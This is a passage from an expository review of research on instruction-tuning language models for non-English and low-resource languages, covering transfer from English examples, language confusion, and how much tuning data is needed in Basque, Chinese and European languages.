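*Instructing Large Language Models for Low-Resource Languages* (Sainz, Perez and colleagues, 2025) deliberately changed how much the base model knew of the target language, which the experiments described so far took as given. The researchers chose Basque, which has no known related languages whose text could help a model, and has about a thousandth as much text as English in Common Crawl, a large public archive of web pages. They trained versions of Llama 3.1 with and without 3.5 billion tokens of plain Basque text, and combined this with instructions in English, Basque, both or neither. About 1,680 Basque speakers then wrote prompts and chose between pairs of answers, almost 13,000 times in total. The researchers used these choices to compute a rating for each model, similar to a chess rating.

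Meta's own tuned version of Llama 3.1 8B received a rating of 722. Training on the Basque text together with English instructions raised the rating to 1,038. With Basque instructions, or with both kinds, it reached 1,050. The margins of error were around 13 points either way, so Basque speakers had no clear preference for the model trained on Basque instructions over the one trained on English instructions. When the model had no other Basque training material, leaving out the Basque text lowered its rating by more than 300 points and its benchmark accuracy by up to 12 points.

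A version with 70 billion weights, also trained without any Basque instructions, was rated 1,141, close to Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 1,153 and somewhat below OpenAI's GPT-4o at 1,188. It matched both on language quality alone. The model needed Basque text to learn the language, but it could learn to follow instructions from English examples. These results are probably the clearest support for the transfer prediction in any of these studies, and the ratings came from people who read Basque rather than from an LLM judge.

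The tuned model still needed some instructions while it learned Basque. When Sainz and colleagues trained it further on Basque text alone, the speakers rated it nearly 100 points lower than versions that also saw instructions, apparently because it had begun to forget how to follow them. English instructions were enough to prevent this. Versions that learned Basque and instruction following together, starting from the base model, did worse than versions that started from Meta's tuned model. Meta's more elaborate tuning evidently carried over to Basque too, and a million synthetic English examples did not fully replace it.

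Refusals of unsafe requests also carried over, though less completely. The 8-billion-weight version built on Meta's tuned model gave unsafe answers to 24% of harmful prompts in Basque and 16% in English. The version built on the base model gave them to 44% in Basque and 20% in English. Meta's original tuned model gave the fewest unsafe answers in Basque, at 8%, but only because it understood the language too poorly to give a harmful answer.

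## How many tuning languages does a model need to answer in the user's language?

English-centric models usually need two or three tuning languages, and the user's language does not have to be one of them. English alone sometimes works, depending on the base model and the training settings. In either case, a model that learned little of the user's language in pretraining may give incoherent answers in it.

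### German questions, English answers

A model tuned in English can understand German text and still reply in English. *Turning English-centric LLMs Into Polyglots* (Kew, Schottmann and Sennrich, 2023) gives two examples from models tuned for the study. When asked to simplify a German sentence meaning "they are regarded as ice-cold eating machines", the model wrote "They are seen as cold-blooded eaters", which is a fair simplification but in English. The other example asked how many of a player's interceptions led to touchdowns, based on a German passage about an American football team. The model answered "two" instead of "zwei", then quoted the German words that supported its answer.

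The failure also occurs when the whole prompt is in German, where it is harder to excuse than in these two examples, which had English instructions around the German text. Kew and colleagues used an automatic language identifier to measure how often replies were in the prompt's language. Llama 2's replies almost always matched after tuning on conversations in more than 30 languages, but not after tuning on English alone. The researchers wanted to know how few languages would be enough.

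### Replacing English conversations 200 at a time

Kew and colleagues tuned the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 on 3,200 English conversations from OpenAssistant. They then replaced 200 of the English conversations with Spanish ones and tuned a new copy of the base model. They added Russian, German, Chinese and French one at a time in the same way, replacing another 200 English conversations and tuning a new copy for each. The total stayed at 3,200, so the non-English share was 6.25% with two languages, 12.5% with three and 31.25% with six.

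They sorted the test languages by the amount of text in Llama 2's pretraining data:

- Seven languages, including German, Chinese and Italian, were high-resource, with an estimated 2.2 to 3.4 billion tokens each.
- Eight, including Portuguese, Korean and Slovenian, were medium-resource, with 0.2 to 1.8 billion.
- Greek, Hindi and Icelandic were low-resource, too rare for Meta to list.

With English, that makes 19 languages, though not every task covered all of them.

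For the chat task, GPT-3.5 translated 300 prompts into each language and graded the answers for helpfulness from 1 to 6. In the high- and medium-resource languages, scores rose markedly when the tuning set included Spanish as well as English, and levelled off at three tuning languages. By then it made little difference whether the test language was in the tuning set. English scores hardly changed as more languages were added.

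In the low-resource languages, scores stayed low whatever the tuning set. The replies looked convincing at first and passed the language identifier, but when Kew and colleagues read them, most were nonsense. A model can therefore score high on reply-language agreement and still give useless answers. Tuning on a few languages can evidently make a model try to reply in Icelandic, but it cannot make up for Icelandic the model did not learn in pretraining.

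The other four tasks gave the model progressively less freedom in choosing a language:

| Task | What the model had to produce | Effect of adding tuning languages |
|---|---|---|
| Simplifying sentences | A new sentence in the same language | Large gain up to two or three languages |
| Finding an answer in a passage | A word, name or number from the passage | Small gain in high-resource languages |
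| Commonsense questions | A letter from A to E | No consistent gain |
| Judging whether one sentence follows from another | Nothing; the researchers compared probabilities | No gain |

In the passage task, the researchers also wrote the opening words of each reply, which gave the model a strong hint about which language to use. In the simplification and passage tasks, the models generally did better when the instruction was in the same language as the text than when an English instruction surrounded non-English text.

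The multiple-choice results suggest that tuning on the extra languages did not improve the model's reasoning or its understanding of the questions. Multiple-choice tasks also can't be used to check whether the model answers in the right language, because the answer "E" looks the same in German and English.

### Separating language choice from quality

Some of the gain in chat came from the scoring rule. GPT-3.5 sometimes gave good grades to answers in the wrong language, so Kew and colleagues automatically assigned the lowest grade, 1, to any reply that failed the language check. If $a$ is the reply-language agreement and $h$ is the average grade of replies in the right language, the average score is

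$$S = a\,h + (1-a)\times 1$$

Suppose a model's German replies deserve a 4, but it answers only 40% of German prompts in German, and the rest get a 1 for being in English. Its average score is $0.4 \times 4 + 0.6 \times 1 = 2.2$. If a few Spanish examples raise the share answered in German to 100%, the score rises to 4.0, although the model writes German no better than before. Giving English replies a 1 makes sense for measuring usefulness, since a German speaker may not be able to read them. But the score alone cannot show how much of the improvement came from choosing the right language and how much from better answers.

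In *Monolingual or Multilingual Instruction Tuning*, Chen, Ji and colleagues (2023) machine-translated the 52,000 examples of the Alpaca dataset into eight languages and tuned several base models on English alone, on each language separately and on mixtures. GPT-3.5 graded the answers to 50 prompts per language. The researchers then changed the grade of every wrong-language reply to zero and recorded how much the total fell. It fell far more for the models tuned only on English than for any others, because they had often written reasonable answers in the wrong language.

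Multilingual examples probably do more than teach a model to reply in the right language. In the PaLM 2 experiment of Shaham and colleagues, nearly all replies were already in the right language, yet a few non-English examples still improved the scores. Perhaps multilingual examples mainly correct the reply language in English-centric models and bring subtler benefits in models that already get it right.

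Chen and colleagues also compared models tuned with equal compute. One of their mixtures covered all nine languages but was no larger than the English set, so it had fewer than 6,000 examples per language. Tuning on this mixture gave much more reliable results across languages than tuning on English alone. English-tuned models kept reasonable scores in Spanish and French but mostly did very badly in Bulgarian, Russian and Chinese. With LoRA, one model tuned on all nine languages generally matched or beat separate models for each language, though separate models were often better with full tuning.

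### More languages or more varied instructions?

Native Spanish and Russian conversations might add new kinds of requests to the tuning set as well as new languages. To separate the two effects, Kew and colleagues repeated the chat experiment with translations of their English conversations, which kept the content the same as the number of languages grew. The results did not differ significantly from those with native conversations, so variety of instructions does not explain the gain.

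In the researchers' main experiment, each new language also added 200 non-English examples. To separate the effect of more languages from that of more examples, they fixed the non-English total at 400 examples and divided it among more and more languages. Scores rose with each language added. Adding Spanish examples without adding languages improved scores less, as expected if the model is learning a general rule. A set with only English and Spanish is compatible with the rule "answer Spanish in Spanish and everything else in English", and Russian examples make that rule less plausible.

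Using a larger or better-trained base model affected the quality of the answers much more than it affected the number of tuning languages needed. Llama 2 70B often did as well in high- and medium-resource languages as in English, but only after tuning on at least two languages. It usually stopped improving after two, whereas the smaller model typically needed three. Answers in Greek, Hindi and Icelandic improved considerably but remained poor. Llama 3 8B, trained on 15 trillion tokens instead of 2 trillion, came close to the much larger Llama 2 overall and did better in Greek and Hindi, but it also needed a second tuning language.

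Falcon 7B was a partial exception. It answered well in French after tuning on English alone, although French made up only about 0.02% of the web text that Kew and colleagues sampled from its pretraining data. They suspect that other parts of the data, including a European web collection, contained more French. Falcon's answers often received the lowest grade in languages other than Chinese and a few major European ones.

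### Language confusion

Marchisio, Ko and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding and Mitigating Language Confusion in LLMs*, use the term "language confusion" for replies that are entirely in the wrong language, switch to it for some lines, or contain a stray foreign word. Their Language Confusion Benchmark covers 15 languages, with 2,600 prompts in the language the user expects back and 4,500 English prompts that ask for an answer in another language.

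The main measure, the line-level pass rate, is stricter than reply-language agreement because a single wrong line makes the whole reply fail:

$$\text{LPR} = \frac{|R \setminus E_L|}{|R|}$$

Here $R$ is the set of all replies and $E_L$ the set of replies with at least one line in the wrong language. A separate word-level rate gives the share of the remaining replies that contain no stray words. That rate can mislead on its own, because a model that answers 99 of 100 Arabic prompts in English and one entirely in Arabic still scores 100%.

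Marchisio and colleagues compared base models with the versions their developers tuned. The table gives the average line-level pass rate for Arabic, Hindi, Japanese, Korean, Vietnamese and Chinese.

| Model | Base version | Tuned version |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B | 98.5% | 6.0% |
| Llama 3 70B | 94.7% | 12.1% |
| Command R | 85.9% | 99.6% |
| Command R+ | 78.4% | 99.2% |

The base Llama models almost always stayed in the language of the prompt, but after Meta's tuning they almost never did in these six languages. Marchisio and colleagues attribute the Llama results to English-centric tuning. Cohere's tuning of the Command models had the opposite effect. The researchers work at Cohere, so they were partly comparing their employer's models with a competitor's, but they published the prompts and measured the pass rates with an automatic check.

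They tested this explanation on the base version of Command R. Its pass rate across all the tested languages was 86.2%. Instruction tuning on English alone lowered it to 77.8%, and further English training on preferences between answers lowered it to 74.3%. Instruction tuning on a mixture with just 10% non-English data raised it to 98.3%. English tuning hurt Command R far less than Llama, possibly because Command R is more multilingual.

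By mid-2024, developers had largely solved the problem for ordinary prompts. Llama 3.1 70B passed 99.0% of the time, against 46.0% for Llama 3, and GPT-4o passed 98.9%. English prompts that asked for another language were harder. GPT-4o passed 97.4% of the simpler ones, but only 82.1% of a set of long and complex ones. Multilingual tuning did not help Command R here, which passed 78.2% after multilingual tuning and 78.3% after English tuning. English examples can teach a model to follow a request such as "Reply in French", which is itself an English instruction.

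A later benchmark by Oh and colleagues (2025), described in *TLPO* (2026), uses conversations in which users mix languages, so the rule of answering in the user's language no longer gives a single correct choice.

### Is a second language necessary?

Kew and colleagues conclude that tuning on two or three languages is "necessary and sufficient" for good answers across languages. Chirkova and Nikoulina disagree that it is necessary, because their Llama 2 models usually answered in the right language after tuning on English alone with a suitable learning rate. The two experiments differed in many ways.

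| | Kew and colleagues | Chirkova and Nikoulina |
|---|---|---|
| Main base model | Llama 2 7B | Llama 2 13B |
| English tuning examples | 3,200 | 15,000 |
| Tuning method | LoRA | Full tuning |
| Learning rate | $10^{-5}$ | $10^{-5}$, the best of three |
| Languages tested besides English | Up to 18 | French, Portuguese, Russian |
| Graders | GPT-3.5, with a penalty for the wrong language | People and GPT-3.5 |

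The small size of the English set is a likely cause. Chirkova and Nikoulina's models overfitted to English at every learning rate they tried when tuned on only 1,000 examples. Kew and colleagues used 3,200 examples and trained for 2,000 steps of 64 sequences each. If each sequence held one conversation, the model saw every conversation about 40 times. That much repetition could have the same effect as too high a learning rate.

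LoRA by itself is a less convincing explanation. Chen and colleagues found that BLOOM, a multilingual model, handled Bengali and Norwegian much better after full tuning on English than after LoRA tuning. But Chirkova and Nikoulina's LoRA model got the same human score for correct language as their fully tuned one, though it needed a learning rate of $10^{-4}$ to get good results. Model size doesn't seem to explain the difference either, since Kew and colleagues' 70-billion-weight model still needed a second language.

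The choice of test languages probably matters as well. Marchisio and colleagues found that Meta's tuned Llama 2 70B passed 87.7% of the time in French, 91.0% in Portuguese and 88.9% in Russian, but only 7.0% in Japanese, 1.0% in Hindi and 0.0% in Korean. Chirkova and Nikoulina tested the first three languages, where Llama 2 does fairly well, so their results don't show that English tuning would be enough for Korean. This can be only part of the explanation, though, because Kew and colleagues found gains from a second tuning language in high-resource languages too.

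One successful recipe is enough to refute the claim that a second language is strictly necessary, at least for those three languages. Kew and colleagues report only one learning rate for English tuning, so they showed only that English alone fell short under their settings. Their conclusion that two or three languages are enough has stronger support, because it held in every English-centric model they tried, provided the model knew the target language. Tuning on 200 examples per language also requires little data.

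### Format or a new skill?

Kew and colleagues think their results support the superficial alignment hypothesis, with an amendment. They suggest that a little multilingual data also teaches "a simple mapping between input and output language", which guides the model to a separate set of formats for each language. The transfer prediction depends on a helpful reply having the same format in every language, and the amendment drops that assumption. If the formats differ, English examples can teach a model to be helpful in English without teaching it to be helpful in German.

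The base Llama 2 and Llama 3 models already matched the prompt's language more than 90% of the time. This suggests that English tuning suppresses a habit from pretraining, and that a few examples in other languages preserve it. If the base models had never matched the user's language, a few hundred examples would have taught them a new skill, however simple, rather than a format.

A base model may stay in German by continuing German text without answering anything. Marchisio and colleagues saw the base version of Command R translate instructions instead of following them, so they put five questions with answers into the prompt, all in languages other than the one being tested. The model then passed 99.0% of the time with no change to its weights. This is strong evidence that tuning does not have to create the rule of answering in the user's language, since the model could already infer it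 from examples. However, the pass rate does not measure the quality of the answers.

Nie, Schmid and Schütze (2025), in *Mechanistic Understanding and Mitigation of Language Confusion in English-Centric Large Language Models*, examined which tokens each layer favoured in a version of Llama 3 8B that had no multilingual tuning. English dominated the early and middle layers even when the model went on to answer correctly in Arabic, Portuguese, Turkish or Chinese. In successful replies, the target language overtook English in the last few layers, but this switch failed in confused replies.

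They then found the first wrong-language token in each confused reply and replaced it with the token that a multilingually tuned version of the model would have written. This raised the average pass rate from 36.5% to 68.9%, and the German rate from 19% to 60%. Where one German token was enough to keep the model in German, the model could evidently already write the language. The multilingually tuned version passed 96.8% of the time, so one token was not always enough.

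Nie and colleagues also switched off 100 neurons for each language, out of 14,336 in every layer. They chose the neurons that mattered most for confusion in the original model and much less in the multilingual one. The share of lines in the right language rose from 36% to 78% on average, and from 23% to 81% in German, but only from 24% to 40% in Korean. Scores on two tests of understanding fell by 1.5 and 0.2 points. Setting neurons to zero adds no knowledge of German, so these gains are hard to explain unless the model already had the ability.

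Qwen3-8B, a newer multilingual model, gives similar evidence. *Language Confusion Gate* (2025) examines points where a token from another language is among the model's likely continuations. The wrong-language token ranked first in 57% of these cases, but a token in the right language was among the top three in 99%. That token was not necessarily the right word. The paper proposes blocking tokens from unwanted languages while the model writes.

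*ReCoVeR the Target Language* (2025) instead adds a vector for the desired language to the model's internal state, and evaluates this method in 18 languages. Other researchers still change the weights. According to *TLPO* (2026), Lee and colleagues (2025) trained models to prefer answers in one language to mixed-language versions. *TLPO* warns that penalising a whole answer may also suppress its correct content, and proposes training on individual tokens instead.

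This evidence suggests that the choice of reply language is a matter of format, at least in languages the base model knows well. But it also weakens the simple form of the transfer prediction, because English examples can select the wrong format for German even when the model has every ability it needs.

### Are more than three languages better?

Tuning on two or three languages may be enough to get replies in the right language, but it may not give the best results on other tasks. Ji and Chen (2024), in *How Many Languages Make Good Multilingual Instruction Tuning?*, tuned the 7-billion-parameter BLOOM model on 52 mixtures. They began with English, then added Chinese, then 50 more languages in alphabetical order. Every language had translations of the same roughly 65,000 instruction examples.

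Average accuracy on two commonsense benchmarks generally rose as languages were added, with diminishing returns, while accuracy on a third benchmark fluctuated. Accuracy dropped sharply on all three when Korean was added, for reasons the researchers could not identify. These benchmarks do not test which language a model replies in, so the results do not contradict the plateau that Kew and colleagues found in chat. The later models were also tuned on much more data in total, not just on more languages.

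Results for individual languages depended on whether the language appeared in pretraining or in tuning:

- Quechua, which was in neither, stayed close to the base model's accuracy.
- Haitian Creole and Basque, which were only in pretraining, did better than in the base model, but adding more tuning languages brought little further gain.
- Estonian, Italian and Thai, which BLOOM's developers had not deliberately included in pretraining, improved when they joined the tuning set. Turkish did not.

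The Haitian Creole and Basque results fit the idea that tuning brings out an existing ability and then adds little. The gains in Estonian, Italian and Thai fit the hypothesis less well, since tens of thousands of examples may teach a model some of a language. English and Chinese showed no obvious gain from the additional languages, and on two of the benchmarks, Chinese scores after tuning were lower than the base model's.

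Ji and Chen also found that accuracy often correlated more strongly with the family relationship between the tuning and test languages than with the number of tuning languages. For Swahili on one benchmark, the correlation was 0.96 for relationship and 0.56 for number. But their measure of relationship adds up the similarity of every tuning language to the test language, including the test language itself once it is in the tuning set. Part of the 0.96 correlation may therefore come from the jump in accuracy when Swahili was added.

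Tuning on one language can also help an unrelated language by reducing interference from that language's neighbours. In *Cross-lingual Transfer Dynamics in BLOOMZ*, Samantaray and Jyothi (2025) further tuned BLOOMZ, an instruction-tuned version of BLOOM, on 103 questions with passages and answers, using one language at a time. On a test in Odia, an Indian language, the model originally scored 25.9 for the overlap between its answers and the correct ones. Its score rose to 49.9 after tuning on German and 56.4 after tuning on Russian, but only to 48.1 after tuning on Odia.

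A model cannot learn Odia from a hundred German examples. Before tuning, BLOOMZ sometimes put Bengali characters into its Odia answers. Samantaray and Jyothi examined its layers and found that German tuning made Bengali and the related Assamese less probable near the output, which left Odia more probable. They do not know why German has this effect, and the internal patterns in two other multilingual models were much less regular.

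Tuning in the test language sometimes lowered the score. Gujarati examples reduced the Gujarati score from 60.8 to 43.7, and Malayalam examples reduced the Malayalam score from 49.1 to 43.2. The researchers think the model began writing too much for a test that rewards short answers. In one German case, the model correctly answered "Persia" before tuning on German and "Persia, after the end of the Muslim conquest" afterwards.

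## Are a thousand examples enough where pretraining was thin?

A thousand examples are usually too few if the base model learned little of the language in pretraining. Hundreds of thousands can make up most of the difference, but tuning on that scale is hard to distinguish from teaching the model the language. The best evidence comes from an experiment on Chinese that varied the amount of pretraining text and the number of tuning examples.

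### Chinese text and Chinese instructions

*LLaMA Beyond English* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) used LLaMA, the family of base models behind LIMA. Meta had deliberately included 20 languages in LLaMA's pretraining data, all in Latin or Cyrillic script, so any Chinese in the data was largely accidental. The researchers continued pretraining the model on 10,000, 100,000 or a million samples of Chinese web text, the largest set being about half a billion tokens. They also used two Chinese versions of LLaMA released by other developers. Chinese LLaMA had an enlarged vocabulary and 30 billion tokens of added Chinese text. Open Chinese LLaMA had 100 billion added tokens, including some English and computer code.

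The researchers then tuned these models on 1,000, 5,000 or 950,000 examples from BELLE, a Chinese instruction set, and tested them on 453 tasks. GPT-4 scored each answer from 0 to 3 for accuracy, fluency, informativeness, logical coherence and harmlessness. The table gives the average of the five scores, then the fluency score alone. The published averages for 5,000 examples do not match the five published scores, so the table gives recalculated values for them.

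| Added Chinese pretraining | Average, 1,000 examples | Average, 5,000 | Average, 950,000 | Fluency, 1,000 examples | Fluency, 5,000 | Fluency, 950,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.224 | 1.222 | 2.379 | 1.194 | 1.279 | 2.767 |
| 0.5 billion tokens | 1.562 | 1.557 | 2.399 | 2.071 | 2.085 | 2.799 |
| 30 billion, new vocabulary | 1.244 | 1.319 | 2.406 | 1.205 | 1.341 | 2.795 |
| 100 billion | 2.108 | 2.059 | 2.464 | 2.584 | 2.481 | 2.858 |

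Almost all the advantage of pretraining on 100 billion added tokens disappeared once both models had seen enough instructions. After tuning on 1,000 examples, the model with the added tokens was 0.88 ahead of plain LLaMA, but after 950,000 examples it was only 0.09 ahead. The fluency gap shrank even more, from 1.39 to 0.09.

The averages make the weaker models look better than they were because they include harmlessness. Every model scored close to 3 on it, presumably because an incoherent answer seldom does any harm. Without harmlessness, plain LLaMA averages 0.79 after 1,000 examples and Open Chinese LLaMA averages 1.89. A fluency score of 2.77 is so near the maximum that GPT-4 could hardly have scored a more fluent model much higher, which may hide some of the remaining difference. Accuracy scores had more room to differ, but they converged too. After 1,000 examples, plain LLaMA scored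 0.48 and Open Chinese LLaMA scored 1.41. After 950,000, they scored 1.78 and 1.89.

In Chinese, going from 1,000 to 5,000 examples made almost no difference. The large improvement came somewhere between 5,000 and 950,000 examples, and nobody tested the sizes in between. If the researchers had stopped at 5,000, they might have concluded that LLaMA had reached the limit set by pretraining. Zhou and colleagues drew a similar conclusion in English when sixteen times as many Stack Exchange answers failed to improve their model. The Chinese results suggest that a plateau over a small range is weak evidence that more tuning would not help.

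Chinese LLaMA is the exception to the general pattern. Although it was trained on 30 billion tokens of Chinese text, after 1,000 examples it did about as badly as plain LLaMA and worse than the version trained on half a billion tokens. Zhao and colleagues blame its enlarged vocabulary, because a model has to learn what each new token means and can't fully use what it already knew about the old ones. To check this, they enlarged LLaMA's vocabulary and trained it on the same half a billion tokens. After 950,000 examples it averaged 2.279, compared with 2.399 for the version with the original vocabulary. Chinese LLaMA's developers had also used low-rank adaptation, which may explain part of its poor result. Its disadvantage had disappeared by 950,000 examples.

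### Does training on 950,000 examples still count as tuning?

LIMA's training set contained about 750,000 tokens. If the BELLE examples averaged 200 tokens each, the large set contained 190 million, about 250 times as many. That would be more than a third of the Chinese text in the researchers' own largest pretraining run. Instruction tuning uses essentially the same loss as pretraining, so a model that learns to predict that many tokens of Chinese replies is learning Chinese, as it would in pretraining.

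The small-data prediction therefore fails for plain LLaMA in Chinese. Defenders of the hypothesis can reply that it assumes sufficient knowledge from pretraining, as the restatement in *M-DaQ* explicitly does, and that LLaMA was trained on too little Chinese. This reply is fair only if sufficiency can be measured before tuning. Otherwise, defenders could explain away any failure as insufficient pretraining.

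One possible measure is perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens among which a model is choosing at each step. Lower is better. The researchers measured it on 200,000 samples of Chinese text, and it falls as fluency after tuning on 1,000 examples rises:

| Model | Chinese perplexity before tuning | Fluency after 1,000 examples |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | 10.151 | 1.194 |
| LLaMA with 10,000 added samples | 8.697 | 1.441 |
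| LLaMA with 100,000 | 6.634 | 1.952 |
| LLaMA with a million | 5.249 | 2.071 |
| Open Chinese LLaMA | 3.924 | 2.584 |

The order is the same in both columns, though five related models are a small sample. With a thousand examples, fluency seems to depend mostly on how well the base model already predicts the language, which fits the superficial alignment hypothesis.

It is harder to tell whether the result with 950,000 examples contradicts the pretraining-limit prediction. It clearly seems to, since fluency rose from 1.19 to 2.77 without any added pretraining, but the researchers didn't compare the tuned model with the base model's best attempts at Chinese, which a strict test would require. Even so, tuning that only brings out an existing ability should need little data. Here, five times as much data had almost no effect and 950 times as much greatly improved the answers, which looks more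 like learning a language than choosing a format.

Plain LLaMA gained 1.16 on average from the larger tuning set, while Open Chinese LLaMA still gained 0.36, mostly in accuracy, informativeness and coherence. The added pretraining therefore replaced about two-thirds of the benefit of heavy tuning, but a thousand examples were not quite enough for either model.

### More Chinese text, hardly higher exam scores

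A model's answers may be better because they draw on more knowledge or because they are better written. To measure knowledge separately, Zhao and colleagues tested the models on standardised exams. C-Eval has 13,948 Chinese questions in 52 subjects, from middle school to professional qualifications, and GAOKAO-Bench has 2,811 questions from China's college entrance exams. AGI-Eval contains exam questions in both Chinese and English, and MMLU is an English test covering 57 subjects.

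On C-Eval, GAOKAO-Bench and AGI-Eval, the 7-billion-parameter versions of LLaMA, Chinese LLaMA and Open Chinese LLaMA did about equally well. Pretraining on another 100 billion tokens had hardly raised scores. LLaMA2-7B and LLaMA-13B, which had no added Chinese pretraining, did better than Open Chinese LLaMA on C-Eval, AGI-Eval and MMLU.

These results are the opposite of what we would expect if a model could use in Chinese only what it had read in Chinese. LLaMA2-7B had seen only about 2.6 billion tokens of Chinese. LLaMA-13B is the cleaner comparison, because its main advantage over LLaMA-7B was its size. Most of what it used to answer Chinese exam questions must have come from text in other languages, chiefly English. This counts against the view that models store knowledge separately for each language, and is consistent with the hypothesis that pretraining as a whole supplies the knowledge.

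Exams suit this kind of transfer, though. A model can apply physics it learned in English to a Chinese exam, but it might need Chinese text to answer a question about a Chinese county. The exams are also multiple choice, so the model doesn't have to write any Chinese. If the 7-billion-weight models were guessing at many of the questions, their scores would be similar even if one knew somewhat more than the others.

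The perplexity measurements add some support. Training on the million Chinese samples, which contained no English, raised the model's English perplexity from 14.7 to 198.8, a severe loss. Open Chinese LLaMA, whose data included English, stayed at 15.0. Yet after tuning on 950,000 examples, the damaged model's Chinese answers scored 1.81 for accuracy, slightly above plain LLaMA's 1.78. The model apparently kept what it had learned from English text even after losing its fluency in English.

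After tuning on 1,000 examples, LLaMA also switched between languages in about 2% to 5% of its replies, though these replies still made sense. In one Chinese answer about American healthcare, the model wrote the Chinese word for "good" and then switched to English, starting with "quality medicine service". Zhao and colleagues suggest that pretraining had already linked the same concepts across languages.

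### Languages outside LLaMA's pretraining list

Tuning can bring out a language the model knows while failing to teach the one in the examples, as a translation experiment shows. In *How Vocabulary Sharing Facilitates Multilingualism in LLaMA?*, Yuan, Yuan and colleagues (2023) tuned the 7-billion-weight LLaMA on up to 10,000 English sentences with translations into a single language, and repeated this for 101 languages. They trained only the embedding layer, which turns each token into a list of numbers, and scored the translations with spBLEU, a version of BLEU.

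Before tuning, LLaMA scored 3.6 when translating into Romanian and 1.1 when translating into Khmer. Tuning on Khmer translations raised the Romanian score to 21.3 but lowered the Khmer score to 0.1. Romanian was among the 20 languages in LLaMA's Wikipedia data, and Khmer was not. The Khmer examples evidently taught the model to translate when asked, but it could do so only into a language it already knew. Tuning on Romanian translations raised the Romanian score to 28.7, so tuning on Khmer had achieved most of that gain without any Romanian examples.

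Yuan and colleagues describe a group of languages, including Tamil, in which neither LoRA nor extensive tuning on large datasets improved translation much. Adding vocabulary did not help either. They found that LLaMA's tokenizer splits words in these languages into too many small pieces, each carrying little information. Removing a prefix that many of the pieces shared improved scores by 2.5 points on average, without teaching the model any more of the language.

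Zhao and colleagues got much better results from tuning in thirteen languages, none of them in LLaMA's Wikipedia data. They compared tuning on 1,000 and 65,000 examples from Bactrian-X, a set of machine-translated instructions with answers that ChatGPT wrote in each language. With the larger number, average fluency rose from 0.78 to 2.38 and accuracy from 0.12 to 1.07. Even in Tamil, fluency rose from 0.91 to 2.46. The two studies don't directly contradict each other, because one tested chat answers and the other tested translation, but a model can evidently learn a good deal of a language from 65,000 full answers.

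With 1,000 examples, the models were close to useless in all thirteen languages, much like Llama 2 after tuning on LIMA alone or when Kew and colleagues prompted it in Icelandic. With 65,000, the results varied:

| Language | Fluency, 1,000 examples | Fluency, 65,000 examples | Accuracy, 65,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indonesian | 1.27 | 2.75 | 1.66 |
| Swahili | 0.71 | 2.71 | 1.57 |
| Vietnamese | 0.62 | 2.60 | 1.36 |
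| Arabic | 1.06 | 2.50 | 1.27 |
| Hindi | 1.06 | 2.34 | 1.01 |
| Gujarati | 0.43 | 1.80 | 0.68 |
| Telugu | 0.56 | 1.74 | 0.54 |

Zhao and colleagues attribute the good results in Arabic, Indonesian and Vietnamese to LLaMA having seen more of these languages. Swahili doesn't fit this explanation, because it came second overall despite being much rarer online than Hindi. The three highest-scoring languages, Indonesian, Swahili and Vietnamese, are the only ones of the thirteen written in Latin script, which LLaMA's tokenizer presumably splits into fewer pieces. The script may therefore have mattered as much as the amount of text. GPT-4 alone assigned these scores, and a Swahili speaker might have rated the Swahili responses lower.

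### A thousand examples in a well-pretrained language

A thousand examples can also fail in a language with plenty of pretraining text. *Investigating Multilingual Instruction-Tuning* concludes that the superficial alignment hypothesis does not generally hold for mid-sized models. The evidence comes from a 7-billion-parameter model partway through training on the 24 official EU languages. It had processed a trillion tokens by the time of the experiment, 8.5% of them German and 4.6% Italian. That is about 85 billion tokens of German, compared with 3.4 billion for Llama 2.

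The researchers translated LIMA into German, French, Italian and Spanish to make LIMA-X, with 1,030 examples per language. They compared it with Bactrian-X, which had about 64,000 examples per language. GPT-4 graded the tuned models' answers from 1 to 10. Models tuned and tested in English scored 1.98 with LIMA-X and 3.85 with Bactrian-X. Those tuned and tested in German scored 1.68 and 3.54, and those tuned and tested in French scored 1.96 and 3.61. The base model scored 1.12 in English and 1.16 in German.

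LIMA-X did badly even in English, which made up 44% of the pretraining data, so thin pretraining in the target language can't explain the result. The researchers attribute it to the small tuning set and conclude that mid-sized models need large ones. But their own control experiment weakens this inference. Bactrian-X still generally did better after they had cut it to the size of LIMA-X, so something else about the examples must have made the difference.

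The reduced Bactrian-X set probably won partly because its answers are shorter. Bactrian-X's answers average 90 words and LIMA's average 419, so the reduced set had about a fifth as much text. Short answers are easier for a weak model to imitate than good 400-word ones. The judge may also have favored Bactrian-X, since an OpenAI model wrote its answers and another OpenAI model graded the results.

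Comparing the reduced Bactrian-X with the full set tests whether the amount of data matters. The full set gave better results overall, with a broadly similar pattern across languages, which is some evidence against the small-data prediction. That evidence is much weaker than the comparison with LIMA-X suggests, because a thousand Bactrian-X examples also did better than a thousand from LIMA-X, so the kind of example mattered too. Results differed for Llama 2 in Chirkova and Nikoulina's experiments, where a reduced version of Dolly failed outside English about as badly as LIMA did.

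The researchers also tuned Mixtral-8x7B, a larger multilingual model from Mistral, and it did well with either small set, which they take as a sign that the hypothesis holds better for more capable base models. That seems plausible, but they never tuned Mixtral on the full Bactrian-X because it would have taken too much compute, so nobody knows how much it would have gained. They graded each model only once. When people judged pairs of German answers, GPT-4 agreed with them in 39% of first-turn cases, though the people agreed with each other in only 56%.

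### Fifty thousand examples can make a model worse

In *EUROALPACA*, Sant, Luque and Escolano (2026) held the number of examples constant and varied their quality. They took about 50,000 examples from a cleaned version of Alpaca and prepared three versions in each of 50 European languages. The first was a plain machine translation. For the second, they used Google's Gemma 4 to identify examples that translation would break, and either left parts of these untranslated or rewrote them for the new language. For the third, called EuroAlpaca, Gemma 4 also checked and repaired every example. They trained a LoRA adapter on each version in each language for four models with 3 to 4 billion weights, which made 600 tuning runs.

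Translation can ruin an example even when every translated sentence is well written. One English example lists "bat", "rat" and "hat" as rhymes for "cat". The German translation lists "Fledermaus", "Ratte" and "Hut" as rhymes for "Katze", but none of them rhymes with it. In another example, the task is to correct "You was late to the party", but the French translation has no mistake to correct. The researchers found that only 54% of the examples could safely be translated in full.

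In the test, the models had to follow instructions that a program can check, such as to write a required number of words. The table gives averages over the four models. A separate test in 36 of the languages measured overlap with reference answers.

| Training data | Instructions followed | Overlap with reference answers |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond the developer's own tuning | 0.309 | 0.124 |
| Machine translation | 0.217 | 0.203 |
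| Task-preserving version | 0.312 | 0.207 |
| EuroAlpaca | 0.349 | 0.223 |

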